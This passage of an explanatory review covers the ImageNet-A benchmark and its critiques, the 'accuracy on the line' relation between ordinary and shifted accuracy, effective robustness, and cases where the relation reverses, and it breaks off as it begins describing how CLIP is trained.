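Some confusions, such as Persian cat with lynx, were far more common than others. To keep the errors varied, the researchers limited each confusion to 15 images on the shortlist. Graduate students who had memorised the classes then spent several months choosing clear pictures that showed the right object and nothing from the other classes.

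| Step | Dragonfly photographs left | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Download from iNaturalist | 81,413 | |
| Filter with two ResNet-50s | 8,925 | 11.0% |
| Allow each confusion at most 15 times | 1,452 | 16.3% |
| Select by hand | 80 | 5.5% |

About one downloaded photograph in a thousand reached the final set. Accuracy on these 80 pictures does not estimate how often a classifier fails on dragonflies in general, because the filter networks gave at least one right answer, or some confidence in it, on nine in ten downloads. The cap of 15 pictures for each wrong answer also had a large effect, since it means the shortlist of 1,452 must contain at least 97 different wrong answers for dragonflies. The students stopped at 80 for lack of time and could have picked hundreds more.

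Hendrycks and colleagues measured how far the result differs from ImageNet with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two sets of pictures by the statistics of a network's internal features. The distance is about 1 between ImageNet's validation and test sets, and about 50 between ImageNet-A and either of them. They estimate that their graduate students could still classify about 90% of the pictures. (They also built ImageNet-O, a companion set of unknown-class images.)

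### Early results

Ordinary classifiers correctly label at least 90% of standard ImageNet photographs of the 200 classes in ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch that was not used to filter the photographs, and its accuracy on ImageNet-A was 2.17%, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. They then tried the usual methods for raising accuracy.

| Network and training | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
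|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 2.17% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 1.68% |
| ResNet-50, style transfer | 2.30% |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 3.8% |
| ResNet-50, Mixup (blends pairs of pictures and their labels) | 6.6% |
| ResNet-50, CutMix (pastes part of one picture into another) | 7.3% |
| ResNet-50, pretraining on Places365, a set of scenes | 1.56% |
| ResNet-50, pretraining on ImageNet-21K, about ten times more pictures | 11.41% |
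| ResNet-152, a deeper version | 6.05% |
| Res2Net-50, with redesigned building blocks | 14.59% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base, a transformer without convolutions | 28.2% |

Style transfer clearly reduced ResNet-50's errors on corrupted pictures and on renditions, but it raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 percentage points. CutMix, the best augmentation method here, raised it by about five points. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) likewise found that training methods meant to improve robustness had little effect on ImageNet-A.

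Training on ImageNet-A itself didn't help either. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned their ResNet-50 on 80% of the set (6,000 pictures) and tested it on the rest. Top-1 accuracy stayed below 2% and top-5 accuracy below 5%. If the pictures had all been hard for one simple reason, such as the photographic style of a particular website, 6,000 examples would probably have helped. The result is consistent with the pictures causing many kinds of error, though the model also had only 30 pictures per class to learn from.

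Changes in architecture gave the largest gains, and Hendrycks and colleagues considered them the most promising approach. However, the comparison with DeiT doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because DeiT's training also used heavy augmentation, including Mixup, which alone had added more than four points to ResNet-50.

### What the errors look like

After looking through tens of thousands of candidate pictures, Hendrycks and colleagues described several patterns in the errors. Networks overgeneralize some visual concepts, labelling thin radiating lines as a harvestman (a long-legged relative of spiders) and metal as a sundial. They confuse tricycles with bicycles or circles, and digital clocks with keyboards or calculators. Some errors involving dragonflies seem to come from colour and texture.

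Other errors seem to come from things that often appear near an object. Networks associate wood with nails, snow with shovels, dumpsters with garbage trucks, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. A leafy branch can be enough for a network to predict "capuchin monkey". Predictions can also be erratic. In different frames of a swimming alligator, the prediction changed between "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

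Some of these examples come with heatmaps. Basart (2021), one of the makers of ImageNet-A, explains in the thesis *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* that they are made with a technique called Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM computes gradients from the network's prediction back towards the image, then colours a region red if it pushed the network towards that prediction and blue if it pushed against it. A red background suggests that the network used the background to make its prediction.

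These descriptions are plausible, but they are impressions from browsing, with no counts to support them, and the heatmaps show chosen cases. The paper gives more direct evidence in one example, where the researchers altered the colours of a photograph that a network had labelled "banana" with high confidence. The network then classified it correctly, so colour clearly mattered to that error, but this is only one photograph.

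### Do the failures show reliance on spurious features?

The filter guarantees that the filtering networks fail, so their scores don't show whether the pictures are hard for other networks. Networks that had no part in the filtering also got most of the pictures wrong. DenseNet-121 scored 2.16%, VGG-19 2.11% and AlexNet 1.77%, and even the best DeiT got more than 70% wrong. It wasn't obvious beforehand that the errors would carry over, because examples that fooled the language model BERT did not reliably fool the weaker GPT-1.

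The transfer is good evidence that image classifiers of the time shared weaknesses, but much weaker evidence of what those weaknesses were. The networks had all learned from the same ImageNet photographs, so they may have picked up the same spurious features. They would also fail together on pictures that were hard for networks of that period, for example because the object was tiny or half hidden.

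*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), which presents a related filtering algorithm, AFLite, acknowledges that removing examples with spurious correlations may also remove easy examples without them. A network could correctly classify a close-up of a dragonfly on a reed by recognizing either the reed or the dragonfly, and the filter would drop the picture in both cases. The remaining pictures are hard, but not necessarily because a familiar cue is missing or misleading. Filtering also makes ImageNet's own photographs look much harder. EfficientNet-B7, one of the strongest networks of 2019, had an accuracy of 63.5% on a validation set filtered with AFLite, compared with 84.4% without filtering.

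In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) drew 100 pictures at random from ImageNet-A and used Grad-CAM heatmaps to find the regions behind a ResNeXt-50's answers. The network classified six pictures correctly. In about 70% of the errors, the region behind the wrong answer did not overlap the labelled object. This is better evidence than a few chosen examples, though the researchers judged the overlap by eye. In those cases the network was responding to something other than the object, but the heatmaps don't show whether the surroundings misled it or the object was too small to register.

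### The tie to ResNet-50

Because the filter was a pair of ResNet-50s, part of the difficulty is specific to that network. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested a ResNet-50 that easily beat AlexNet on ordinary ImageNet photographs but scored 0.21% on ImageNet-A, compared with AlexNet's 1.75%. The set consists of ResNet-50's errors, so AlexNet's higher score doesn't show that it is more robust. For this reason, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* classifies ImageNet-A as an "adversarially filtered shift" and treats it separately from sets such as ImageNet-V2.

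The pictures selected depend on the classifier used as the filter. Taesiri and colleagues used CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures from the web. CLIP scored 71% on ImageNet-A. From seven existing benchmarks, they collected the pictures that CLIP misclassified at all 324 zoom settings tried, and called the result ImageNet-Hard. Leading classifiers scored below 19% on it at the usual resolution of 224 × 224 pixels. A researcher can thus obtain very low scores for almost any generation of classifiers by filtering with a strong classifier from that generation. Scores depend partly on the filter, and small differences between networks that resemble it mean little.

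This objection has limited force because the pictures were also hard for networks designed differently from ResNet-50. In 2019 and 2020, such networks, when trained on ImageNet alone, did not recover most of their ordinary accuracy on these pictures.

### Clutter, object size and framing

Li and colleagues compared ImageNet-A with ordinary ImageNet photographs and noticed that the ImageNet-A pictures were more cluttered, the objects often took up much less of the picture, and some objects were in unusual places. For instance, stingrays in ImageNet are mostly in water, while some in ImageNet-A lie on the shore.

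To find out how much this mattered, ten volunteers drew a box around the labelled object in each picture, and the researchers tested networks on the contents of the boxes. (They dropped 127 pictures, mainly ones that had several classes in them or that didn't show the labelled object.)

| Network | Whole picture | Cropped to the object |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 25.17% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.85% | 34.80% |
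| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09% | 49.29% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp, a form of adversarial training | 44.73% | 59.63% |

ResNet-50's accuracy starts at zero because the filter kept only photographs it got wrong, so almost any change to them could have led it to classify a few correctly. But ResNeXt-101 was not used in the filtering, and its accuracy rose by 29 points.

Cropping removes an object's surroundings and also enlarges the object, because a network resizes its input to a fixed number of pixels. Li and colleagues separated the two effects by feeding ResNet-50 the crops at roughly the size the object had in the whole picture. For example, an object that measured 107 × 73 pixels in a 224 × 224 picture went in at 112 × 112. Accuracy was 16.94% on these crops and rose to 25.17% when every crop was enlarged to 224 × 224. By this estimate, removing the surroundings accounts for about two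 thirds of the gain from cropping, and enlarging the object accounts for the rest. Enlargement helped most with the smallest objects. Among 868 pictures whose object spanned no more than an eighth of the frame, doubling the scale raised accuracy from 7.6% to 27.5%.

A network can get some of the same benefit without human help. Li and colleagues trained an object detector, which proposes boxes and labels their contents, on ImageNet pictures alone. With ResNeXt-101 as its core, its accuracy was 22.31%, compared with 7.43% for the plain classifier at the same resolution. Their best combination, which used EfficientNet-B7 and AdvProp, reached 53.95%.

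Framing alone also affects accuracy. When Taesiri and colleagues enlarged each ImageNet-A picture and cropped its centre, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from almost zero to 14.58%. They found that objects in ImageNet-A are unusually concentrated in the middle. Zooming in on the centre rather than the least useful of eight other positions raised the best achievable accuracy by about 25 points on ImageNet-A, but by only one to five points on ImageNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. A model could therefore improve on ImageNet-A partly by learning to zoom in on the centre, without getting better at recognising objects in unusual forms.

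How much of this counts against the original claim depends on which feature of the surroundings caused the errors. If a network misses a stingray because it isn't in water, it is clearly relying on a spurious feature. Clutter is a different problem, as it was with ObjectNet, because the network may have named another object in the photograph. Missing a tiny object is largely a matter of resolution. Cropping removes both unusual places and clutter, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

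### Replies to the critics

People don't need the picture to be cropped. If the estimate of 90% is roughly right, a good classifier should be able to handle small objects and busy backgrounds. Li and colleagues accept this for small objects and unusual backgrounds, but not for pictures that contain several classes. They object that, in practice, many classifiers are part of larger systems that find and enlarge the object first, and that a test for such classifiers should leave the background out.

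Cropping also leaves most of the errors in place for the weaker networks. ResNet-50 still misclassified three quarters of the cropped pictures, and the best network in the comparison misclassified two in five. Taesiri and colleagues used a more lenient test, counting a picture as solved if any of 36 useful zooms led to the right answer. ResNet-50 solved 56% of ImageNet-A this way, compared with 18% for random guessing, but picking the right zoom required knowing the answer.

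The critics, Li and colleagues, built a reduced set called ImageNet-A-Plus to test how well classifiers recognize an object with little interference from the background. They removed pictures in which the object was very small for its class, and then those that ResNet-50 could classify once cropped. They trimmed the remaining 3,286 so that the object filled about as much of the frame as is normal for its class in ImageNet. EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp scored 49.6% on the trimmed pictures and 35.5% on the same pictures untrimmed.

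Two people then classified 600 pictures from ImageNet-A-Plus, after practising on ordinary ImageNet photographs and passing a test on them. They scored 79.5% and 76.7%, and at least one of them was right on 92% of the pictures. The best network scored nearly 30 points lower. That gap is too large to be due to chance, although two annotators are very few and two other candidates had failed the qualifying test. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the objects, which may be partly hidden, degraded or seen from an odd angle. Pictures that both people got right also tended to be easier for the networks.

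ImageNet-A-Plus used a second round of filtering with ResNet-50, so its absolute scores again depend on the filter. The comparison with people still suggests that ImageNet-A contained many pictures that people could recognise but the classifiers of the time could not. Clutter and size explain part of the difficulty, and spurious features very probably explain another part, but a score on ImageNet-A can't show how much each contributes. Measuring their contributions would require pictures in which only the suspected cue changes.

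### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Accuracy on ImageNet-A rose quickly once models trained on far more images. Li and colleagues cite a 2020 result of 83.7% for a larger EfficientNet trained on a huge collection of extra images. They warn that images gathered from the internet might come from the same sources as ImageNet-A.

Recent papers measure accuracy in two ways, and the results aren't interchangeable. In a zero-shot test, the model compares the picture with the class names, without having been trained for the task on ImageNet's labelled pictures. In a linear probe, researchers freeze the network and train a single linear layer on ImageNet's training pictures to turn the network's internal features into class scores.

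*Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest score among these papers, a zero-shot accuracy of 92.6% for its largest model, PEcore G. The model was trained on 5.4 billion captioned pictures and then on 22 million captioned videos. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 86.9% for a linear probe on a seven-billion-parameter model trained on pictures without labels or captions. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports a linear-probe score of 88.9% for a Meta model trained on social-media images and videos.

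| Model | Zero-shot | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| PEcore G | 92.6% | 89.0% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | 90.5% | 84.6% |
| Xray-Visual | 86.6% | 88.9% |
| DINOv3 | | 86.9% |
| DINOv2, its predecessor | | 81.7% |

The best of these scores are close to the 90% estimated for people, but that estimate is too rough to show whether models or people are ahead. Smaller models of the same families still do much worse. Bolya and colleagues report 62.4% for PEcore B, which has about a twentieth of the vision parameters of PEcore G. The gap between the two models is 30 points on ImageNet-A, compared with 7 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs (78.4% and 85.4%). Some of the gap on ImageNet-A may come from resolution, since many of the objects in its photographs are small and PEcore B takes images 224 pixels wide, half the width that PEcore G takes.

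## How accuracy on shifted images follows ordinary accuracy

Classifiers that are more accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs are usually more accurate on shifted images too. PEcore G, for example, is more accurate than PEcore B on both ImageNet and ImageNet-A. Recht and colleagues found that every model lost accuracy on ImageNet-V2, but the ranking of models barely changed. Later work with many more models found that the relation is often close enough to predict a classifier's shifted accuracy from its ordinary accuracy. A method that raises shifted accuracy may therefore have made the classifier better in general without making it more robust.

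### A straight line on a stretched scale

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared more than 3,000 models on images from their training source and on shifted images. For each shift, they plotted each model's accuracy on the shifted images against its ordinary accuracy. On many shifts, the points fell close to a straight line when both axes used the probit scale.

The probit function, written Φ⁻¹, is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. A rise from 50% to 55% is 0.13 units on this scale, while a rise from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors, is 0.36. Probit values have no upper or lower limit, but accuracy stops at 100%, so a straight line in plain percentages can hold only over a limited range. Miller and colleagues found clearly straighter trends on the probit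 scale or the similar logit scale.

Which model seems to lose more accuracy depends on the scale. On ImageNet-V2, AlexNet lost 12.5 percentage points of accuracy and the best model at the time lost 10.7, but in probit units AlexNet lost less, 0.31 compared with 0.36. The best model's smaller loss in percentage points is therefore weak evidence that it was more robust.

The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the fitted line accounts for. CIFAR-10.2 is a re-collected version of CIFAR-10. CINIC-10 has the same ten classes, but its pictures come from ImageNet.

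| Training images | Shifted test images | Models | R² on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with changed brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images (FMoW-WILDS) | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
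| Camera traps (iWildCam), networks pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera traps (iWildCam), networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

The models trained on CIFAR-10 included random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers as well as modern networks, and they all fell on the same line when accuracy on CIFAR-10.2 was plotted against accuracy on CIFAR-10. Changing a network's size, stopping its training early or training it on as little as 1% of the images only moved its point along that line.

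R² is this high partly because the models' accuracies range from very poor to excellent, so differences of a few points between similar models hardly lower it. Miller and colleagues also make a stricter conjecture, that on shifts such as ImageNet-V2, a model trained in the standard way on the ordinary training set has a shifted accuracy within one percentage point of the line.

### Why a line might appear

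Older theory bounds the gap between the two accuracies using a measure of how different the two distributions are. The points could lie anywhere within that bound, so the theory doesn't predict such a line. Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which one appears.

Suppose there are two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and each image is a list of d numbers. The images of class y form a round Gaussian cloud with centre yμ and standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ answers with the sign of θ·x, and its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖). The shift moves the centre to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length one, and changes the standard deviation to γσ. Putting the new values into the same formula gives

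$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{shifted}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ordinary}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The second term differs between classifiers, but its typical size shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 95% ordinary accuracy gets about 87.5% on shifted images, and one with 80% gets about 72%.

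The derivation assumes that the shift is unrelated to the classifier. The linear relationship can fail if an attacker picks Δ after seeing the weights, or if the classifier was pretrained on data that contain information about the shift. It also fails if the cloud is stretched in some directions and the shift adds equal noise in every direction, because this changes the cloud's shape.

Miller and colleagues tested this last prediction on CIFAR-10. Ordinary Gaussian noise gave an R² of only 0.44, while noise with the same covariance as the images, which varies most in the directions where the images vary most, gave 0.93. The theory models the data as two Gaussian clouds, which photographs don't resemble, but it probably identifies part of the cause because it correctly predicted which kind of noise weakens the trend.

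### Effective robustness

If the line is known, one can ask whether a method takes a classifier above it. Taori and colleagues proposed this measure in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* and called it effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc₁ is the ordinary accuracy of model f, acc₂ is its shifted accuracy, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy that the line gives for a model with ordinary accuracy x. (This β is unrelated to the β in the Gaussian model.) Taori and colleagues fitted the line only to models trained without any special robustness method.

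In their example, model A gets 80% on ordinary images and 75% on shifted ones, and model B gets 90% and 76%. Calculating effective robustness requires a line, so suppose that standard models lose 0.575 probit units on this shift. Model B's ordinary accuracy of 90% is 1.282 units, and subtracting 0.575 leaves 0.707, or 76%. Model B is therefore on the line and has no effective robustness, although its shifted accuracy is higher than model A's. For model A, the line gives 0.842 − 0.575 = 0.267 units, or 60.5%. Its actual 75% is 14.5 points higher, which is its effective robustness.

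Model B is still the better choice for the shifted images. Effective robustness is a way to judge methods, and making a model worse can raise it. Miller and colleagues point out that mixing a classifier's answers with random ones moves it above the line. If model B guessed at random among 1,000 classes on half of the images, its accuracy would be about 45% on ordinary images and 38% on shifted ones. The line gives 24% on shifted images for that ordinary accuracy, so the worsened model would have an effective robustness of about 14 points.

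Taori and colleagues therefore added a second measure, relative robustness, which is a network's accuracy on shifted images with the method minus its accuracy on them without it. A useful method raises both measures. In one of their tests, which uses the worst prediction among neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the average relative robustness of the ResNet-50 networks was −8.5 points, so they were on average less accurate on these frames than a ResNet-50 without adversarial training.

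Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, uses "effective robustness" to mean shifted accuracy divided by ordinary accuracy, and warns that this isn't the original definition. This ratio still depends on ordinary accuracy. On the line in the example, a model with 80% ordinary accuracy has a ratio of 0.76 and a model with 90% has a ratio of 0.84, though neither has any effective robustness by the original definition. In Ponnock's experiments with networks that learned to copy another network's attention maps, the ratio rose with longer training while the distance from the fitted line fell.

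### Few methods beat the line

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, including 86 that used a method meant to improve robustness and 30 trained on far more data than ImageNet-1k. On ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and two sets of video frames, the robustness methods gave little or no consistent gain over the accuracy predicted from a model's ordinary ImageNet accuracy.

Among networks more accurate than ResNet-50, the main ones above the line had trained on much more data, and they were only slightly above it. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the line, several ResNeXt networks trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above, and an EfficientNet that used 300 million images from a Google collection was 1.1 points above. For the EfficientNet, this meant a drop of 7.5 points on ImageNet-V2 instead of 8.6. More training data did not always help,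 since a ResNet-101 trained on the same Google collection was 0.23 points below the line.

To study the effect of dataset size alone, Taori and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second of the images. Accuracy fell with each cut, but effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 didn't change. The networks trained on more data therefore probably benefited from something other than having more images of the same kind.

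Robustness to artificial damage also carried over poorly to the re-collected test sets. Across the non-standard models, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, and for adversarial attacks it was −0.05. Some individual corruptions, such as blur and brightness, were better predictors than the average across corruptions, but training on them didn't produce effective robustness on the re-collected sets.

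Some training methods give more effective robustness on renditions than on re-collected photographs. On ImageNet-R, DeepAugment combined with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. One adversarially trained network had 22.7 points and was also 5.7 points more accurate than the same network without adversarial training. Methods that disturb texture probably have little to correct in re-collected photographs, which keep their usual textures.

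On ImageNet-A, the relationship between shifted and ordinary accuracy bends at the accuracy of ResNet-50, the network used to filter the pictures. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 are near chance on ImageNet-A, and above that point every extra percentage point on ImageNet brings at least eight on ImageNet-A. The filter causes the bend, so each side needs its own fitted line.

### Tissue slides from a new hospital

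On Camelyon17-WILDS, the tumour test with slides from an unseen hospital, ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the shifted images have no precise linear relation. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance in this two-class task) to 95% on the new hospital's slides. Most of the spread remained after averaging each model over ten training runs. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't tighten the relation, and strong augmentation reduced the spread but didn't remove it.

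One possible cause of this spread is that many patches come from the same slide or hospital and look alike, so the test contains fewer independent cases than patches. When Miller and colleagues imitated this by building CIFAR-10 test sets from altered copies of a few pictures, the shifted accuracies spread out more. That makes the explanation plausible for Camelyon17 but doesn't confirm it. Whatever the cause, two networks that look equally good on familiar slides may differ by 40 points in accuracy on a hospital's own slides.

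Higher ordinary accuracy can even go with lower accuracy on shifted images. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found cases of this on the same slides in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks already trained on Camelyon17 from different random starts, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer with ten random seeds for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly all ten networks, the versions with higher ordinary accuracy tended to have lower accuracy on the new hospital.

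The ordinary accuracies in that experiment covered only a narrow range. To widen it, Teney and colleagues trained 24 last layers at a time and penalized them for relying on the same features. The downward trend then became obvious. In some plots, shifted accuracy first rose with ordinary accuracy and then fell, which suggests that past some point a model fits peculiarities of the training hospitals.

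Earlier studies could easily miss this. When Teney and colleagues kept only the versions trained for ten passes and put all ten networks in one plot, the downward trends disappeared and the points formed a vertical stripe. The usual practice of keeping only the version with the best ordinary accuracy can also hide a trade-off, because it discards the versions that would reveal it.

Teney and colleagues' clearest evidence comes from last layers that they deliberately made unusual and that few people would deploy. But they also found inverse relations of varying strength between ordinary and shifted accuracy on four of five other datasets, using well-known training methods and recording results after every pass through the training data. One of the four was Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background usually matches the type of bird. They don't claim to know how common such cases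 are.

### How a spurious feature can reverse the trend

Teney and colleagues prove that the reversal can occur even in linear regression. In their setting, a spurious feature equals the label plus noise, and the shift changes the amount of noise.

For example, suppose the reliable features alone predict a number with a mean squared error of 1 on both ordinary and shifted data. Now add a spurious feature whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in training. The best regression puts 99% of its weight on the new feature, and the ordinary error falls to 0.01. If that standard deviation rises to 3 after the shift, the same regression has an error of about 8.8, compared with 1 for the model that uses only the reliable features.

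On many image sets that contain spurious features, accuracy on shifted images still rises with ordinary accuracy, so some other factor determines whether the harm from those features outweighs the general gain. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, argue that wrong labels in the training set can make the harm larger than the gain. A network that reaches 100% training accuracy has learned the wrong labels too. The features that define a class can't explain those labels, so the network has to use nuisance features, which have no bearing on the class.

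Their theorem concerns a linear classifier and a shift that changes only the nuisance features. The classifier uses n nuisance features, each with a weight between τ and M in size. On average the shift pushes against these weights with strength γ, and σ measures its randomness. If C is the largest score that the classifier gives to any image it puts in the positive class, and C is no more than nτγ, the shift flips the answer for such an image with a probability of at least

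$$1 - e^{-\Gamma}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{n\,(\tau\gamma - C/n)^2}{2\sigma^2 M^2}$$

When τ = M = σ = 1, γ = 0.5 and C = 20, 50 nuisance features give Γ = 0.25, and the shift flips at least 22% of the answers. With 100 nuisance features, Γ is 4.5 and this lower bound rises to 99%. Each nuisance feature pushes the classifier slightly toward the wrong answer, and together they outweigh the evidence from the features that matter.

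The theorem covers only shifts that oppose the learned weights on average. Sanyal and colleagues argue that a shift exactly perpendicular to the weights would be very unusual, and they extend the result to mixtures of shifts in different directions. But the size of the effect depends on how strongly the shift opposes the weights, which a user can't know beforehand.

In their synthetic experiments, more training data made the problem worse. With the percentage of wrong labels fixed, a larger training set contained more of them, and the classifier used more nuisance features to memorise them. As the amount of data increased, ordinary accuracy rose and accuracy on shifted data fell.

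They also tested two sets of images. In the first, a small network classified handwritten digits as below five or not, and a digit's colour matched its label more often in training than in the shifted test. Ordinary and shifted accuracy rose together when few labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions when many were.

The second experiment used satellite images in which the researchers had tied the type of site to the region of the world. They trained more than 400 networks, with these results:

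| Training labels | Did the networks fit every training label? | Relation between ordinary and shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | Positive |
| Corrupted with probability 0.5 | Yes | Negative |
| Corrupted with probability 0.5 | No, because of early stopping, regularisation or small size | Positive but weaker |

The spurious feature alone didn't reverse the trend, and neither did the wrong labels unless the networks memorised them. The satellite experiment shows one way a trend can reverse, but its label noise was extreme. It doesn't establish how often the much lower noise in real training sets is enough to reverse a trend.

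### What an average over all shifted images can hide

Over a whole test set, accuracy on shifted images rises roughly linearly with ordinary accuracy. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for parts of well-known test sets where it falls as ordinary accuracy rises. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted images each model got right.

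An algorithm called OODSelect then searches for a subset of a chosen size. It gives every image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimize the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the selected images. The researchers used some models to choose the images and others to measure the correlation.

The table shows the largest subsets found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. The object-recognition datasets PACS and VLCS combine different artistic styles and different photo collections, respectively.

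| Shifted test set | Images | Largest subset with a negative relation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, one photo collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, one camera-trap site | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

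The models classified chest X-rays by whether they showed any abnormal finding. The correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.86 on all the X-rays together, but −0.60 on the selected 77%. A hospital that chose the model with the best overall accuracy could therefore get worse results for most of its patients.

The algorithm searches for negative correlations, so it will tend to find them. Testing on separate models partly addresses this concern, because a subset whose correlation was negative by luck for one group of models shouldn't stay negative for another. The negative correlations also held, though their strength changed, when the two groups had different architectures. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern.

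Still, the search selects the images on which better models do worse and leaves out the rest. For average accuracy over all X-rays to rise, accuracy on the remaining 23% has to rise more than three times as fast as it falls on the selected 77%. Both groups are extreme, and a clinic would see one without the other only if some property of the patients divided the images in the same way.

There is little evidence for such a property. Salaudeen and colleagues compared the medical records of the selected X-rays with those of the full set and found a modest but real difference in one group of conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, which had a prevalence of 68% in the selected X-rays and 61% in the full set. In Terra Incognita, the selected pictures include partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the pictures left out resemble the training set. Automatic descriptions of the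 subsets gave inconsistent results. The researchers note that networks may use features that people can't see or name, which is possible but makes the explanation hard to test.

*ConceptScope* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2025) instead divided ImageNet's validation pictures by content. About 75% of ImageNet's leatherback turtles are on beaches, for instance, so a turtle elsewhere is less typical. Across 34 models, those that did better on pictures with typical objects and surroundings also tended to do better on pictures with neither, and the same was true of ImageNet-Sketch. Reversals therefore aren't a general feature of rare images, at least in ImageNet, though comparing broad groups could hide smaller reversals.

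A related criticism, made in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), is that test sets with a strong rising line lack the harmful changes in spurious features that they are supposed to test. If grass appears with cows in both the training and the test pictures, a model that relies on grass will do well on both. The line may then reflect which shifts researchers have collected more than how safe it is to rely on spurious features. Worst-group accuracy tests that reliance more directly.

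### Using the line

The line relating ordinary accuracy to shifted accuracy is most useful for comparing models on a shift that has already been measured. If enough standard models have labelled results on ImageNet-V2, researchers can use the line to estimate a similar new model's accuracy there and check whether a robustness method improves accuracy beyond that estimate. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting both accuracies and showing the method on a scatter plot. The models used to fit the line need to resemble the new model. On iWildCam, networks pretrained on ImageNet follow a different line from those trained from scratch, and on CIFAR-10.2, CLIP lies slightly above the usual line.

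Predicting accuracy on a new shift requires the slope and position of its line, which come from labelled images of that shift or from indirect evidence such as how often models agree with one another. Miller and colleagues think it reasonable to expect a line on shifts similar to those that already have one, but similarity is hard to judge in advance. For example, FMoW-WILDS (satellite images) and Camelyon17-WILDS (tissue slides) both test models on images from outside their training conditions, but FMoW-WILDS has a line with an R² of 0.984 and Camelyon17-WILDS has no usable line.

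When a new hospital or camera site has no labelled images of its own, choosing the model with the best ordinary accuracy is a sensible default. If it has even a few hundred, it is safer to test several models on them, including versions saved earlier in training, and to check results for separate groups of patients or sites as well as the average.

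## What the scores mean for models trained on web images

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, scored far higher on shifted test sets than ImageNet models with similar ordinary accuracy. It may have learned to recognise objects in unfamiliar forms, or its training images from the web may have already included those forms. If the training images included them, a high score on test sets designed for ImageNet models does not show robustness to unfamiliar images. Label errors and differences in scoring make the newest models' scores even harder to interpret.

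### How CLIP classifies a picture

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million image-text pairs from the web for *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. To cover many subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query.

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, and each turns its input into a vector of length one. During training, the two networks receive a batch of N pairs. If $u_i$ is the vector of image i, $v_j$ the vector of text j and τ a learned scale, their similarity is $s_{ij} = \tau\, u_i \cdot v_j$. The networks learn by minimising

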